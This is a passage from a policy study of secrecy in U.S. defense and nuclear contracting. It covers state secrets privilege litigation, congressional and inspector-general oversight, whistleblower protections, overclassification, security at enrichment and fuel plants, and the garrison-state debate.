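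Differences in detection rates could reverse a comparison between contractors and the government. Suppose, as an invented example, that investigators discover five thefts in ten years among 800,000 contractor employees, and fifteen among 3.2 million government employees and soldiers. That makes 0.63 thefts per million people per year for contractors and 0.47 for the government, so the contractors' rate is a third higher. Now suppose that companies catch 80 percent of their thieves and the government catches only 40 percent. The true rates are then 0.78 for contractors and 1.17 for the government, so the government's rate is 50 percent higher. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so counts of discovered thefts can't show which group has the higher true rate.

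The number of people with access is also uncertain. Even with an exact headcount, a fair leak rate would have to weight employees by their access, because many see a Secret document only occasionally while a few run networks that hold millions of files. Counting facilities doesn't help, since a facility can be a one-person office or a huge factory. Comparisons over time are harder still, because one theft today may take as much material as thousands of earlier ones. Boyce could remove only what he could carry or photograph, whereas Snowden could copy more in a few months than a Cold War spy could have read in a lifetime.

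If DCSA thoroughly inspected a random sample of facilities every year and published the results, outsiders could at least see whether protection was improving. The agency instead prioritizes the facilities it considers most at risk. That makes sense with a small staff, but as a result its findings do not represent contractors as a whole.

### Government offices leak too

Defenders of contractors can point out that many of the worst spies worked directly for the government. Aldrich Ames of the CIA, Robert Hanssen of the FBI and John Walker of the Navy all spied for Moscow for years. Chelsea Manning, who gave hundreds of thousands of documents to WikiLeaks in 2010, was an Army private.

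The Snowden case is evidence against the view that private firms are uniquely careless or greedy, because a civil servant with the same administrator rights could have copied the same files. Moving secret work from companies into government offices would not obviously make it safer.

But the nuclear-state thesis concerns secrets that must not be lost even once, so it does not depend on contractors being worse than the government at keeping them. Suppose each organization that holds such a secret, whether a company or an agency, has a 1 percent chance of losing it in any year. A single holder would then have about a one in three chance of losing it within 40 years. With 20 independent holders, the chance that at least one loses it would be about 18 percent in the first year.

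The country could survive the known losses. The NSA could replace cipher keys after Boyce, and the Navy could change a missile's design after 2018, at great expense. The record is therefore consistent with premise 5 of the counterargument, that contractors have kept secrets well enough to prevent very great harm. But it supports the premise less than it seems to, because most of the secrets in the record were never dangerous enough to test it. The harm from a stolen weapon design may also appear only in a war, so a theft from years ago could still turn out to be a catastrophe.

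## What courts, Congress and whistleblowers can learn

Besides theft, secret work can go wrong when a contractor builds a weapon that fails, overcharges for it, or helps an agency break the law. Secrecy can hide these problems from the people who might correct them. Independent review, the third test of bounded secrecy, therefore depends on what courts, Congress and the company's own employees can find out and what they can do about it.

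### The accident report in Reynolds

The *state secrets privilege* lets the federal government keep evidence out of a civil lawsuit if disclosure would endanger national security. Only the government can claim the privilege, but it can do so even in a suit between private parties.

The Supreme Court set out the rules in a case brought by the widows of three civilian engineers. On October 6, 1948, the engineers were aboard an Air Force B-29 that was testing secret electronic equipment when an engine caught fire. The plane crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing them and six of the crew. The widows sued the government for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused to show it even to the trial judge, so the judge treated negligence as proved and awarded the widows $225,000 in total.

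The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that judgment in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). It held that the head of the department must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege. A judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose military secrets. The more the other side needs the evidence, the harder the judge should probe, but no need can overcome the privilege once the judge is satisfied that secrets are at stake. The judge should not insist on reading the document if the circumstances already show the danger. Here the secret equipment on board was enough to show the danger, and the Court added that the widows could have questioned the three surviving crew members, whom the Air Force had offered to make available.

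The widows settled for 75 percent of the original award. In 2000 Judith Palya Loether, the daughter of one of the engineers, obtained the declassified report from a man who collected such documents. *The State Secrets Privilege* (Fisher, 2007) notes that it contained only a few references to secret equipment, which newspapers had mentioned the day after the crash. But the report showed that the Air Force had not installed heat shields on the engines or briefed the engineers on parachutes and emergency exits. The widows had asked whether anyone had prescribed changes to the engines to prevent overheating, and the government had answered no. The report blamed the base commander, the mechanics and the crew, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, a group that gives journalists legal help.

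The families went back to court and accused the government of fraud, but they lost in the Third Circuit in *Herring v. United States of America* (2005). The court read the Air Force's claim as covering the workings of the B-29 as well as the secret equipment, as the widows' own lawyers had in the 1950s. It also doubted that judges could tell which details would have interested a Soviet spy fifty years earlier, such as the report's call for a plane that could drop bombs and fly at 20,000 feet.

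Fisher replies that everyone knew a B-29 could do both, and that the trial judge could have read the report in private. A federal judge in New York had done so in 1949 with a Navy report on another crash, found no military secrets in it and released it. Fisher's argument is stronger, because the appeals court had to decide only whether officials had committed fraud, which is very hard to prove. Its ruling does not establish that the Air Force needed to hide the report from a judge. The widows gave up a quarter of their award, and the families did not learn the cause of the crash for half a century.

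### A failed defense and an unfinished airplane

On May 17, 1987, an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 of its crew. The estate of one of them, Earl Patton Ryals, sued General Dynamics, Raytheon and four other companies, alleging that they had negligently designed, built and tested the ship's defenses, including the Phalanx, an automatic gun meant to shoot down missiles. The Secretary of the Navy claimed the state secrets privilege for the weapons' technical data and for the ship's rules of engagement, the orders on when a commander may fire.

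In *Zuckerbraun v. General Dynamics Corporation* (1991), the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of the suit. To win, the estate had to show what the weapons were supposed to do, whether the crew had tried to use them, and whether they had failed because of the companies' negligence. All the evidence on these questions was secret. The court saw no point in having a judge read it privately, because any document relevant to the case would be privileged. According to the Fifth Circuit, a trial judge in Texas did read secret documents in a parallel suit, namely the Navy's full investigation and an admiral's affidavit. The judge then dismissed that suit as well.

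The published version of the Navy's investigation had blamed the ship's officers and found the Phalanx in standby mode, so the families might have lost in an open trial too. But their case ended without a trial, and the companies never had to show that their equipment worked.

A company can also escape liability because secrecy hampers its defense. *The State Secrets Privilege* (Elsea and Liu, 2022), a Congressional Research Service report, describes a suit against Raytheon by the widow of Nathan White, a Navy pilot killed by an American Patriot missile that Raytheon made. The judge thought the widow might have been able to make her case from public evidence, but dismissed the suit in 2008 because Raytheon could not defend itself without revealing secrets.

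Secrecy can also hurt contractors in disputes with the government. In 1988 the Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas, which Boeing later bought, to develop the A-12, a stealth aircraft for carriers, at a fixed price of $4.8 billion. By the end of 1990 the companies were almost two years late, and in January 1991 the Navy canceled the contract for default. The companies had spent $3.88 billion and received $2.68 billion, of which the Navy demanded about $1.35 billion back.

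The companies argued that the government had caused the delay by withholding what it knew about building stealth aircraft. The government gave ten members of their legal team access to secrets about two earlier stealth planes so they could prepare this defense. In March 1993 a former Navy official revealed military secrets in testimony that neither side's lawyers were cleared to hear, and copies of the testimony circulated for a month before security officials noticed. After a second leak that July, the Air Force warned that even innocuous questions might expose more secrets, and the trial court stopped the inquiry.

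In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously refused to decide who was right. Because the companies could not present their defense, the government could not collect on its claim. The companies kept the $1.35 billion but could not recover the $1.2 billion they had spent beyond what the Navy had paid them, and the Navy had no airplane. The parties settled the rest of the dispute three years later. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government and Contractors Seek to End Long-Running “A-12” Litigation*, the companies gave the Navy aircraft, credits and services worth $400 million, and the government paid nothing on their claims.

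The Court pointed out that contractors can plan for this risk, for example by negotiating earlier payments. The privilege is hardest on the people with the least connection to the secret work, such as a sailor's family, because they have no contract to negotiate.

### Cases that survive the privilege

Claiming the state secrets privilege doesn't always end a case. Crater, a small company, accused the contractor Lucent of infringing its patent on an underwater connector for optical fiber, and the Navy blocked the search for evidence. An appeals court upheld the privilege but ruled that the trial court should not have dismissed the suit, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Navy Sinks Lawsuit with State Secrets Claim* (2005). But in 2026, the government used the privilege to defeat a patent and copyright suit over identification software, according to Law360's *Gov't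 Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege*.

Goitein argues in *The State Secrets Sidestep* that courts have struggled since 1953 with basic questions, such as when a privilege claim over particular evidence justifies ending a whole case. The Supreme Court left many of these questions open in 2022, when it refused to let a Guantánamo prisoner question two former CIA contractors about his detention. It held that a publicly reported fact can still be a state secret if the government has not confirmed it. Justice Gorsuch wrote in dissent that judges should often examine the evidence in private.

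In criminal cases, unlike in civil ones, the government has to drop the case if it withholds secrets that the defendant reasonably needs. So an engineer on trial for leaking has a stronger claim to secret evidence than a pilot's widow suing over the secret missile that killed him.

### What Congress sees

Members of Congress do not need personnel clearances, and committees can question officials and contractors behind closed doors. For most classified contracts, the main limit on their oversight is time. The limits are stricter for *special access programs*. People must be on an approved list to see information from these programs, in addition to meeting the usual clearance and need-to-know requirements.

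The U.S. Code's *Special access programs* requires the Secretary of Defense to report on these programs by March 1 each year to the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses. The report gives the total budget request and describes the individual programs and their costs. The department cannot start a new program until it has notified the committees and waited 30 days.

The Secretary can leave details out of the report if including them would harm national security. The program is then called *waived*, and under the U.S. Code the Secretary must give the missing information and the reasons for omitting it to the chair and senior minority member of each committee, eight people in all. They can ask questions and resist the budget request, but they cannot explain their objections to the colleagues whose votes they need. Few of their staff can help them check what officials say.

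Similar laws cover other departments. The head of the nuclear weapons agency can waive even the advance notice of a new program, again by telling only the committees' leaders. Agencies that none of these laws cover must notify the leaders of Congress, and *50 U.S.C. § 3348a* bars them from spending money on a program until they have briefed those leaders.

The A-12 program shows that Congress can be misinformed about a secret program when the official briefing it is misinformed. The Navy ran the A-12 as a special access program, and in April 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney gave Congress a reassuring account of it. Within weeks the companies told the Navy that they would miss the schedule and exceed the price. Congress knew that the program existed and what it cost, but didn't know it was failing because Cheney didn't know either.

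### How an employee can report wrongdoing

The people most likely to know that a program is failing are the contractor's own employees. Suppose one of Larkfield's engineers discovers that the company has billed the Navy for pump tests it never ran. Federal law protects her if she reports gross waste, gross mismanagement, a danger to public safety or a violation of law connected with the contract. She may go to:

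- a manager at Larkfield whose job includes investigating misconduct
- the Navy officials who oversee the contract
- the Defense Department's inspector general, its internal but largely independent investigator
- GAO, the Justice Department or another law enforcement agency
- a member or committee of Congress

The law gives the whistleblower no right to disclose classified details to anyone not authorized to receive them. She can tell her local representative that Larkfield faked the tests, but she can disclose the submarine's noise levels only to a cleared investigator in a secure room. If she tells a newspaper about them, she can go to prison.

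If Larkfield fires her for reporting the fraud, she can complain to the inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The department can then order Larkfield to rehire her and pay her lost wages. If the department refuses or does not act in time, she can sue the company before a jury.

These rights do not extend to disclosures about intelligence agencies' work. Since 2018 a separate law has protected those agencies' contractor employees when they report to an inspector general, agency leaders or the intelligence committees. But they cannot sue and have to rely on the executive branch to enforce it. Snowden did not have this protection in 2013, but it would not have covered his disclosures to journalists anyway.

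Larkfield could also punish the engineer without firing her, by misusing its duty to report adverse information. If a manager tells DCSA that she has become erratic and careless with documents, DCSA may suspend her clearance. Larkfield can then take her off the project because she no longer has access, and the suspension may still apply if she changes employers.

A 2014 law forbids officials to suspend or revoke a clearance in retaliation for a lawful disclosure, and Congress clarified in 2018 that this covers contractor employees. The engineer can complain to an inspector general and later ask a panel of three inspectors general for a review. The panel can only recommend that the agency restore her clearance, and under *Egan* courts will rarely second-guess the agency. The 2014 law binds officials, not companies, so she would have to challenge the manager's report under the contractor law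 and prove that it was a reprisal. Her chances depend heavily on records that the company controls.

### Sibel Edmonds

Sibel Edmonds began translating for the FBI soon after the September 11, 2001, attacks, as an individual contractor rather than an employee of a cleared company. She told her superiors that a colleague had mishandled translations and had suspicious foreign contacts. The FBI ended her contract in March 2002, and she sued.

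EBSCO's *State Secrets Doctrine*, a reference article, reports that the FBI had confirmed some of Sibel Edmonds's allegations in briefings to Congress. In May 2004 the Justice Department retroactively classified those briefings and insisted that members of Congress take related documents off their websites. A judge dismissed her suit that summer under the state secrets privilege. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2005, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

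The Justice Department's inspector general had meanwhile investigated the same events with full access to the secret files. An unclassified summary, published in January 2005, found that other evidence supported many of Edmonds's core allegations about the colleague and that the FBI had not investigated them properly. It also found that her complaints had contributed to the FBI's decision to end her contract. But she did not get her job back or receive any damages.

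The department also gave up its retroactive classification in 2005, after a watchdog group challenged it in court. It had kept the information secret for months, though it could not defend doing so.

### Overclassification

Outsiders cannot easily measure how often officials classify information unnecessarily, because they cannot read the documents. The best-known estimates come from insiders. At a House hearing in August 2004, Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon official, thought that perhaps half of classified information did not need to be classified. William Leonard, then director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), put the share even higher. Both estimates were impressions rather than results from a sample.

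The appeals panel that can hear contractors' challenges also rules on requests from the public to declassify particular documents. In most of those cases, it has released at least part of what the agency wanted to withhold. This shows that agencies often defend secrecy that other officials reject, though not that most secrets are unnecessary, since requesters choose promising documents.

ISOO, part of the National Archives, audits the classification system and oversees the NISP. Its director can order an agency to declassify information it classified improperly, though the agency can appeal to the President. The office is tiny compared with its task. Agencies and contractors reported about 95 million derivative classification decisions in fiscal 2012, and ISOO has since stopped publishing such counts.

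Contractors have little reason to correct overclassification. An engineer who leaves a secret test report unmarked causes a security violation, while marking a harmless one Secret causes some inconvenience. The company can challenge the customer's classification guide, but it would have to use its own time to question the agency that pays it. Overclassification also strengthens the state secrets privilege by increasing the amount of evidence that officials can call secret when someone sues.

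### Who can ask the questions

Defenders of the system can fairly say that outsiders do review classified contracts. GAO's auditors read the files on 93 contractor violations, and the Defense Contract Audit Agency has a branch of cleared auditors for secret programs. The Secretary of Defense can stop an inspector general's investigation to protect national security, but must then explain the decision to congressional committees. The Edmonds case strongly supports the defenders' argument, because an inspector general established facts that a court had declined to examine.

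Critics can answer that auditors and inspectors mostly pursue questions that they or their informants think of. People harmed by a secret program may not know it exists, so they cannot ask anyone to investigate it. This happened to customers of American telephone companies after September 11, when the National Security Agency intercepted some Americans' communications without warrants and companies gave it customer records. Newspapers revealed the program in December 2005, and dozens of lawsuits followed, most against the companies.

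Elsea and Liu describe what happened to the lawsuits. A judge refused to dismiss a suit against AT&T because the program was no longer much of a secret. In 2008 Congress gave the companies retroactive immunity, and courts then dismissed most of the cases. An Islamic charity, Al-Haramain, sued the government instead. It had unusually good evidence, a Top Secret document that the Treasury had given it by mistake and that allegedly proved the agency had spied on it. An appeals court ruled that the charity could not use the document, and without it the charity could not show that it had been a target. The charity later won a ruling, but an appeals court overturned it.

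These customers had never agreed to any restriction or vetting, so their case concerns the freedom of outsiders as well as independent review. The program faced public challenge because people with access broke the rules and talked to reporters. Congress then debated it openly and chose to protect the companies. That decision was democratic, but it left the customers without a remedy.

Fisher proposes that judges warn the government it will lose a case if it refuses to show them the evidence in private. Under this rule, the widows of the B-29 engineers would have kept their full award, and the Air Force could still have withheld its report. The proposal would do less for the family of Earl Ryals, because the defendants in that case were companies with no power to release the Navy's secrets.

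## Private companies under nuclear secrecy

Hayes and Ayres were writing about plutonium, so private companies that hold nuclear secrets or the material for a bomb are a fairer test of their argument than ordinary defense contractors. The companies in this section answer mainly to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the civilian agency that licenses nuclear plants, rather than to DCSA.

### Secret from the moment it exists

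The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), or on the use of that material to produce energy. Other information becomes classified only when an official decides that its disclosure would harm national security, but anything that fits this definition is classified automatically unless officials have already released it. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* gives the usual term for such information, "born classified". The Department of Energy controls it for the whole government under the Act, according to the department's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018).

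Information can also be Restricted Data no matter who produced it. If an engineer without a clearance at Larkfield Sensors uses textbooks and her own money to work out a new way to enrich uranium, the result can be Restricted Data, although the Navy could not classify a sensor she invented under the same conditions. Quist points out that the Act forbids her to pass the idea on without authorization, but not to have it. Because she has no clearance, she might have no right to keep her own notes.

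Taken literally, the definition would cover part of any physics library. In practice, the government has declassified a great deal, and the Act requires it to keep reviewing the rest. Under a 1998 rule, only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy can decide that private work done without a government contract is Restricted Data. The current text in the eCFR requires them to make the decision in writing and does not let them delegate it. The first such decision, in June 2001, concerned SILEX, a process for enriching uranium with lasers.

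Before that rule, the government mostly relied on requests. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In 1979 another magazine, *The Progressive*, refused to withhold an article on the hydrogen bomb, and a federal district court issued a preliminary injunction against it. The government dropped the case after essentially the same information appeared elsewhere.

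*The Progressive* had never agreed to keep anything secret, so the injunction directly restricted the freedom of outsiders, which is the fourth test of bounded secrecy. No appeals court ruled on the injunction, and the constitutional question remains open. Quist knows of no other lawsuit over Restricted Data against a private party that refused to comply. This is weak evidence of government restraint, because there is no court case when a publisher gives in, as *Scientific American* did.

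### From state monopoly to access permits

Private scientists kept nuclear secrets before the government asked them to. In 1940 physicists in the United States began to withhold papers on uranium fission from publication. One withheld paper showed that graphite would work well as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons. German scientists measured graphite wrongly and turned to heavy water but never had enough of it. The wartime Manhattan Project then placed many employees of private companies and universities under strict government secrecy for the first time.

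In 1946 Congress made nuclear energy a state monopoly under the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). A company could see Restricted Data only if it needed the data for defense work. From 1951 there was a small exception for industrial study groups, which numbered 18 by the end of 1954. The 1954 Act was meant to bring in private power companies. It added "industrial progress" to the official reasons for sharing information. It also let the AEC declassify data that posed no "undue risk", whereas the earlier law had required that publication have no adverse effect on security.

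The Act did not expressly let companies see secrets for commercial purposes, so the AEC created its own Access Permit Program on April 20, 1955, to allow it. The AEC also began issuing a limited "L" clearance to people who needed only Confidential information, in addition to the full "Q" clearance.

Access permits still exist. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Permits for Access to Restricted Data* (1976), a company, unlike Larkfield, needs neither a government contract nor a sponsor to get one. To see most Confidential data, it only has to show that it might use them in its business. For Secret data, it has to show a need. Permits don't cover Top Secret information or weapons design. A permit normally lasts two years, and the company's employees still need individual authorizations before they can read any of the data.

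The terms are much harsher for companies that want to enrich uranium. Such a company must be free of foreign ownership, control or influence, report its technical results to the Department of Energy every quarter, and open its experimental equipment to inspectors. It has to license its inventions to the government at a reasonable royalty, and to other firms if the department asks. It may not share even its own Restricted Data with anyone the department has not approved. These terms apply even if the company wants no government data.

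A company accepts all this voluntarily, but it has little protection if the government changes its mind. The department can revoke a permit whenever it decides that doing so is in the public interest. In the 1960s four companies with permits were doing private research on gas centrifuges, the machines that now enrich most of the world's uranium. The AEC asked them to stop, and according to Quist all four did.

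### A European plant in New Mexico

The centrifuge plant that the United States eventually got belongs to Urenco, a company that grew out of a 1970 treaty between Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. In a centrifuge, uranium gas spins so fast that the heavier atoms press against the wall. The lighter uranium-235, which sustains a chain reaction, stays nearer the center, where a scoop collects it. The gas passes through a long series of machines, and each makes it slightly richer in uranium-235. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235. The plant near Eunice, New Mexico, at first enriched it to 5 percent for power reactors, and in October 2025 the NRC allowed it to go up to 10 percent, according to the Nuclear Energy Security Monitor's *NRC authorizes Urenco USA to produce LEU-plus fuel* (2025). The design of the machines is secret because similar ones could also enrich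 uranium to the roughly 90 percent typically used in weapons.

Urenco USA, legally named Louisiana Energy Services, sells uranium enrichment to power companies and does not need a classified government contract to fall under the National Industrial Security Program (NISP). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is one of five agencies that can clear companies under the program, and the NISPOM rule counts a cleared licensee as a contractor. To grant a facility clearance, the NRC approves the company's written plan for protecting classified matter, examines its foreign ties and reviews its security. The company submits its key managers for personnel clearances and appoints a US citizen as security officer. The Code of Federal Regulations requires it to report significant changes in its ownership or debts within 30 days.

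The plant missed the August 2021 deadline for contractors to comply with the NISPOM rule. In June 2022 the NRC's *Compliance with 32 Code of Federal Regulations Part 117* (2022), a letter to the company, excused the delay and gave the plant until the end of October. Inspectors who visited that April had found that the plant was protecting its classified matter adequately under the NRC's own rules. The NRC's *Approval of URENCO USA Compliance Plan* (2023) accepted the plant's plan for meeting the rule and granted two waivers until February 2026.

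The National Enrichment Facility in New Mexico was mostly foreign-owned. Urenco held 70.5 percent of the venture, and Westinghouse, which ultimately belonged to the British government, held another 19.5 percent. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report for the National Enrichment Facility* (2005) traced Urenco's own shares in equal thirds to the British government, a company almost wholly owned by the Dutch government, and two German utilities. At an ordinary contractor, such ownership would normally call for a special security agreement or a proxy agreement. But in March 2005 the Department of Energy advised the NRC that additional protective measures would bring "no additional benefit" to national security, and the NRC waived them for this license. A year later Urenco bought out Westinghouse, and NRC staff again found that the venture met the rules on foreign influence.

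The waiver makes sense because Urenco developed the centrifuges in Europe, and a board of American outside directors could hardly have kept it from knowing how they work. A treaty provides much of the protection instead. In 1992 the three European governments and the United States agreed that the technology, the uranium and any Restricted Data from the plant would be used only for peaceful, non-explosive purposes. The text, in the German Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zu der Vereinbarung vom 24. Juli 1992* (1994), also lets Urenco and the three governments see Restricted Data that the plant generates, under an agreed procedure. A later treaty, in the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the Government of the United States of America* (2012), covers newer plants and leaves the 1992 terms in force at Eunice.

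Congress was much stricter with American enrichment technology. When it privatized the government's enrichment corporation in the 1990s, it barred the NRC from certifying any buyer owned, controlled or dominated by foreigners (NRC 1997).

The public record of losses at Eunice is short. In 2016 a contract worker put a small classified component into a colleague's lunchbox. The colleague unknowingly carried it home, where he found it, secured it and then brought it back. The NRC banned the first worker from licensed nuclear work for a year. The NRC's *2019 Fuel Cycle Facilities*, a list of enforcement actions, records a violation at the plant, probably the same episode, in which Confidential matter was outside an approved container and then left the site. Nothing suggests that a foreign service got the component, but the plant's exit controls failed to stop it from leaving.

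Urenco's security record in Europe is far worse. Before the plant opened, the campaign group Public Citizen reported in *Urenco Limited* (2004) that critics blamed the company's lax security for helping nuclear technology spread to countries such as Pakistan. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco and took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

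Khan was working under Dutch rules, so his theft is not evidence about American rules. But it shows that a private company can hold a secret whose loss changes the world. It also shows that Ayres's argument is weaker for information than for plutonium. Nobody can recover a copied design by searching a city, and its effects take years to appear, so the Netherlands had no reason to impose a curfew.

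### Guarding uranium that could become a bomb

Ayres's argument fits two other plants better. BWX Technologies in Lynchburg, Virginia, and its subsidiary Nuclear Fuel Services in Erwin, Tennessee, make fuel for government reactors, chiefly those in the Navy's ships. They also dilute weapons-grade uranium for use in power plants, according to RadWaste Monitor. Theirs are the only two fuel plants the NRC puts in Category I, which means they may hold at least five kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as calculated by a formula that weights each material.

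The NRC secretly specifies the kind of attack that such a plant must be able to defeat, including the attackers' numbers, weapons and tactics. Nuclear power plants have to withstand sabotage, and the two fuel plants also have to prevent theft by outsiders and by their own workers. Armed guards, fences and alarms protect the site. The guards search people and vehicles for weapons and explosives on the way in, and they check for hidden material on everyone who leaves an area where weapons-usable uranium is kept.

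Employees whose jobs would let them steal uranium, alone or with others, need a special NRC authorization based on a federal background investigation. Unlike the clearance an engineer at Larkfield needs to read secret documents, this authorization covers access to uranium, so a maintenance worker at Erwin may need it even if he never opens a secret document. The plants also test workers for drugs and alcohol and keep accounts of the uranium.

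The NRC stages a mock attack on each plant every three years. Its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* for 2025 describes the procedure. Inspectors first walk the site, study where the defenders stand and play out attacks on a model. They then write scenarios aimed at the weak points, with help from active-duty special operations troops. A mock force carries these out with simulated weapons, and part of the plant's guard force tries to stop it while other guards protect the real uranium.

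In 2025 the NRC rated 30 such exercises at reactors and fuel plants effective, one marginal and two ineffective. It does not publish which sites failed. Its six inspections at the two fuel plants found three violations, all minor and all in access control. For 2015, RadWaste Monitor reported 15 inspections and four violations, one of them more serious. The two years are hard to compare, partly because a government shutdown interrupted inspections in 2025.

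The inspectors also needed oversight. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Force-on-Force Security Inspections of Fuel Cycle Facilities* (2018) recommended that the agency write a procedure for protecting classified information during the mock attacks used in these inspections.

Ayres expected the pressure on such plants to push only toward more security, but lately it has pushed the other way. A 2024 law and a 2025 presidential order directed the NRC to make its oversight more efficient, and after 2028 the agency plans to stop staging mock attacks and instead watch a single exercise that the operator runs. The change may be unwise, but it is evidence against the idea that nuclear security can only tighten. It is weaker evidence against Ayres's claim about what happens after a theft, because no known theft has tested these plants' rules.

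### How far the burdens reach

| | Larkfield Sensors | Urenco USA | BWX Technologies and Nuclear Fuel Services |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Why the rules apply | A classified contract | An NRC license and classified technology | An NRC license for weapons-usable uranium, and classified work |
| Who needs federal vetting | Eight people with access to secrets | People with access to secrets | Those people, and workers who could steal uranium |
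| Foreign ownership | Allowed with separation from the owner | Mitigation waived in 2005, with a treaty in place | American-owned |
| Mock attacks | None | None | Every three years |
| Government inspections | Due yearly, often late | Yearly for information security | Six at the two plants in 2025 |

DCSA completed about one review for every three of its facilities in fiscal 2025, while the NRC made three inspections per fuel plant, though many of those inspections cover a single subject. Fuel plant workers also put up with more than Larkfield's engineers do, because searches and drug tests are part of their ordinary working day. They accepted these conditions when they took the job, but consent means less in a small town like Erwin, where few other employers could offer comparable work.

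People outside the fence need no authorization and nobody searches them, but they are affected by secrecy about the plant. In the late 1970s the NRC wanted to restrict security plans that belonged to private operators and that it had no power to classify. In 1980 Congress created a category for them called Safeguards Information. It covers unclassified details such as how a company protects its uranium, and the law prohibits their unauthorized disclosure. Quist's account of the drafting suggests that Congress showed some restraint. An early version would have let the NRC withhold anything whose release "could have" a significant adverse effect. Congress feared that this required no real evidence of harm, so it let the agency withhold information only when it could reasonably expect such an effect.

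Winner described this kind of spread, and a worse example later occurred in Erwin. In March 2006 about 35 liters of highly enriched uranium solution leaked inside the Nuclear Fuel Services plant and could have started an accidental chain reaction. Since 2004 the NRC had kept documents about the plant from the public for security reasons, and the town did not learn of the leak until 2007. After members of Congress protested, the NRC reversed the policy and released many of the documents. The correction worked, but for a year people living next to the plant could not ask about a safety risk unrelated to theft.

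There has also been one possible theft of the kind Ayres feared. In the mid-1960s the AEC found that NUMEC, a private maker of nuclear fuel in Apollo, Pennsylvania, could not account for roughly 100 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for several bombs. Some officials suspected that it had gone to Israel. The FBI put the company's president under surveillance, but no investigation established whether anyone had stolen the uranium or the plant had lost it in its pipes and waste. No troops searched American cities, but this counts only slightly against Ayres, because the suspected recipient was a friendly government rather than a group threatening to set off a bomb within hours.

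### The missing plutonium economy

None of these cases tests Ayres's main forecast, because American utilities never recycled plutonium on a commercial scale. Nuclear Fuel Services extracted plutonium from spent fuel at West Valley, New York, until 1972. In April 1977 President Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing because he feared it would help other countries get the bomb. A large reprocessing plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, never operated commercially. President Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but by then reprocessing looked too expensive. The access permit rules still have a category for companies that want plutonium production data to build a chemical processing plant.

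The two fuel plants differ from the economy Ayres described in more than size. Most of their highly enriched uranium is for one customer, the government. He was thinking of a commercial fuel regularly shipped all over the country, and guards at two fixed sites have no comparable task.

Vetting is the one part of the forecast where scale may not be the obstacle. About forty times as many contractor employees are now under continuous vetting as the Office of Technology Assessment expected to need clearances in the nuclear fuel industry by 2000. But Ayres's worst predictions were about informers, wiretaps and searches among people unconnected to the industry, and counting cleared employees cannot test those predictions. Better evidence would have to come from a country with a working plutonium industry, such as France, where a largely state-owned company reprocesses the fuel.

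Ayres had already conceded that private nuclear companies had a good record. Lynchburg and Erwin extend that record by half a century, under much heavier guard, but only for the small industry that he had exempted from his argument.

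## Whether the contractor record contradicts the thesis

Two plants, Lynchburg and Erwin, are too few to show how guarding dangerous things affects a whole society. The Cold War is a bigger test. The United States armed itself against a nuclear rival, mostly through private companies, and stayed a democracy. *Security Lessons from the Cold War* (Sapolsky, Gholz and Kaufman, 1999) puts the cost at more than $13 trillion over nearly 45 years and concludes that the country paid it without giving up political freedom.

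### The garrison state that did not arrive

The fear that security would end democracy is older than nuclear power. In *The Garrison State*, the American political scientist Lasswell (1941) described a society in which soldiers, the "specialists on violence", replace businessmen as the most powerful group. He reasoned that once bombers could kill civilians as easily as troops, the whole nation would become one military enterprise, and its rulers would have to manage work, incomes and morale. He expected them to abolish legislatures and rival parties, absorb every independent association into the government, and make work compulsory on pain of death. He called this future probable but not inevitable, which is a weaker claim than Hayes's "must".

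Friedberg (2000), in *In the Shadow of the Garrison State*, explains why the United States did not become a garrison state. He starts with European history, in which rulers who needed armies to survive had to build tax systems and bureaucracies, so war produced strong states. Distance protected the United States from this pressure until the Second World War, and even then there was strong resistance to it. The separation of powers gave opponents of a stronger executive many chances to block its growth. Ideas mattered too, because a politician could damage a proposal by calling it statist, and many senior officials sincerely believed that they should limit their own power.

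Friedberg follows this collision from 1945 to about 1961 in five areas: taxes and spending, the draft, arms production, military research, and the industries that supply defense. In each, he looks for the alternatives that had a real chance of adoption and finds that the main ones would have required a more intrusive state. Comparing policy with these alternatives matters because the American state plainly did grow, but Friedberg claims it grew much less than the Soviet threat could have justified.

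Arms production is the area most relevant to the contractors. According to Marcus's *Studies of the Defense Contracting Process*, a law review article from the 1960s, federal arsenals made almost all of the Army's weapons and ammunition and a good share of the Navy's ships before the Second World War. By 1958 government plants accounted for less than 10 percent of the resources used for weapons. The Washington Examiner's *Fortress America*, a review of Friedberg's book by the historian Victor Davis Hanson, cites the M-16 rifle and the Pershing missile as private designs that the government chose over those of its own arsenals. According to the review, the draft took 6 percent of eligible young men in 1953 and less than 0.5 percent in 1960.

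Convenience is another explanation, besides distrust of the state, for the move to private firms. Sapolsky and colleagues stress that contractors could hire engineers without civil service rules and already knew how to build the aircraft that now mattered most. If convenience was the main reason, the preference for private firms could disappear once public arsenals worked better. It is also doubtful that private production kept the country free, because the United States was already a democracy in 1939, when the government made most of its own weapons, although defense was then a very small part of the economy.

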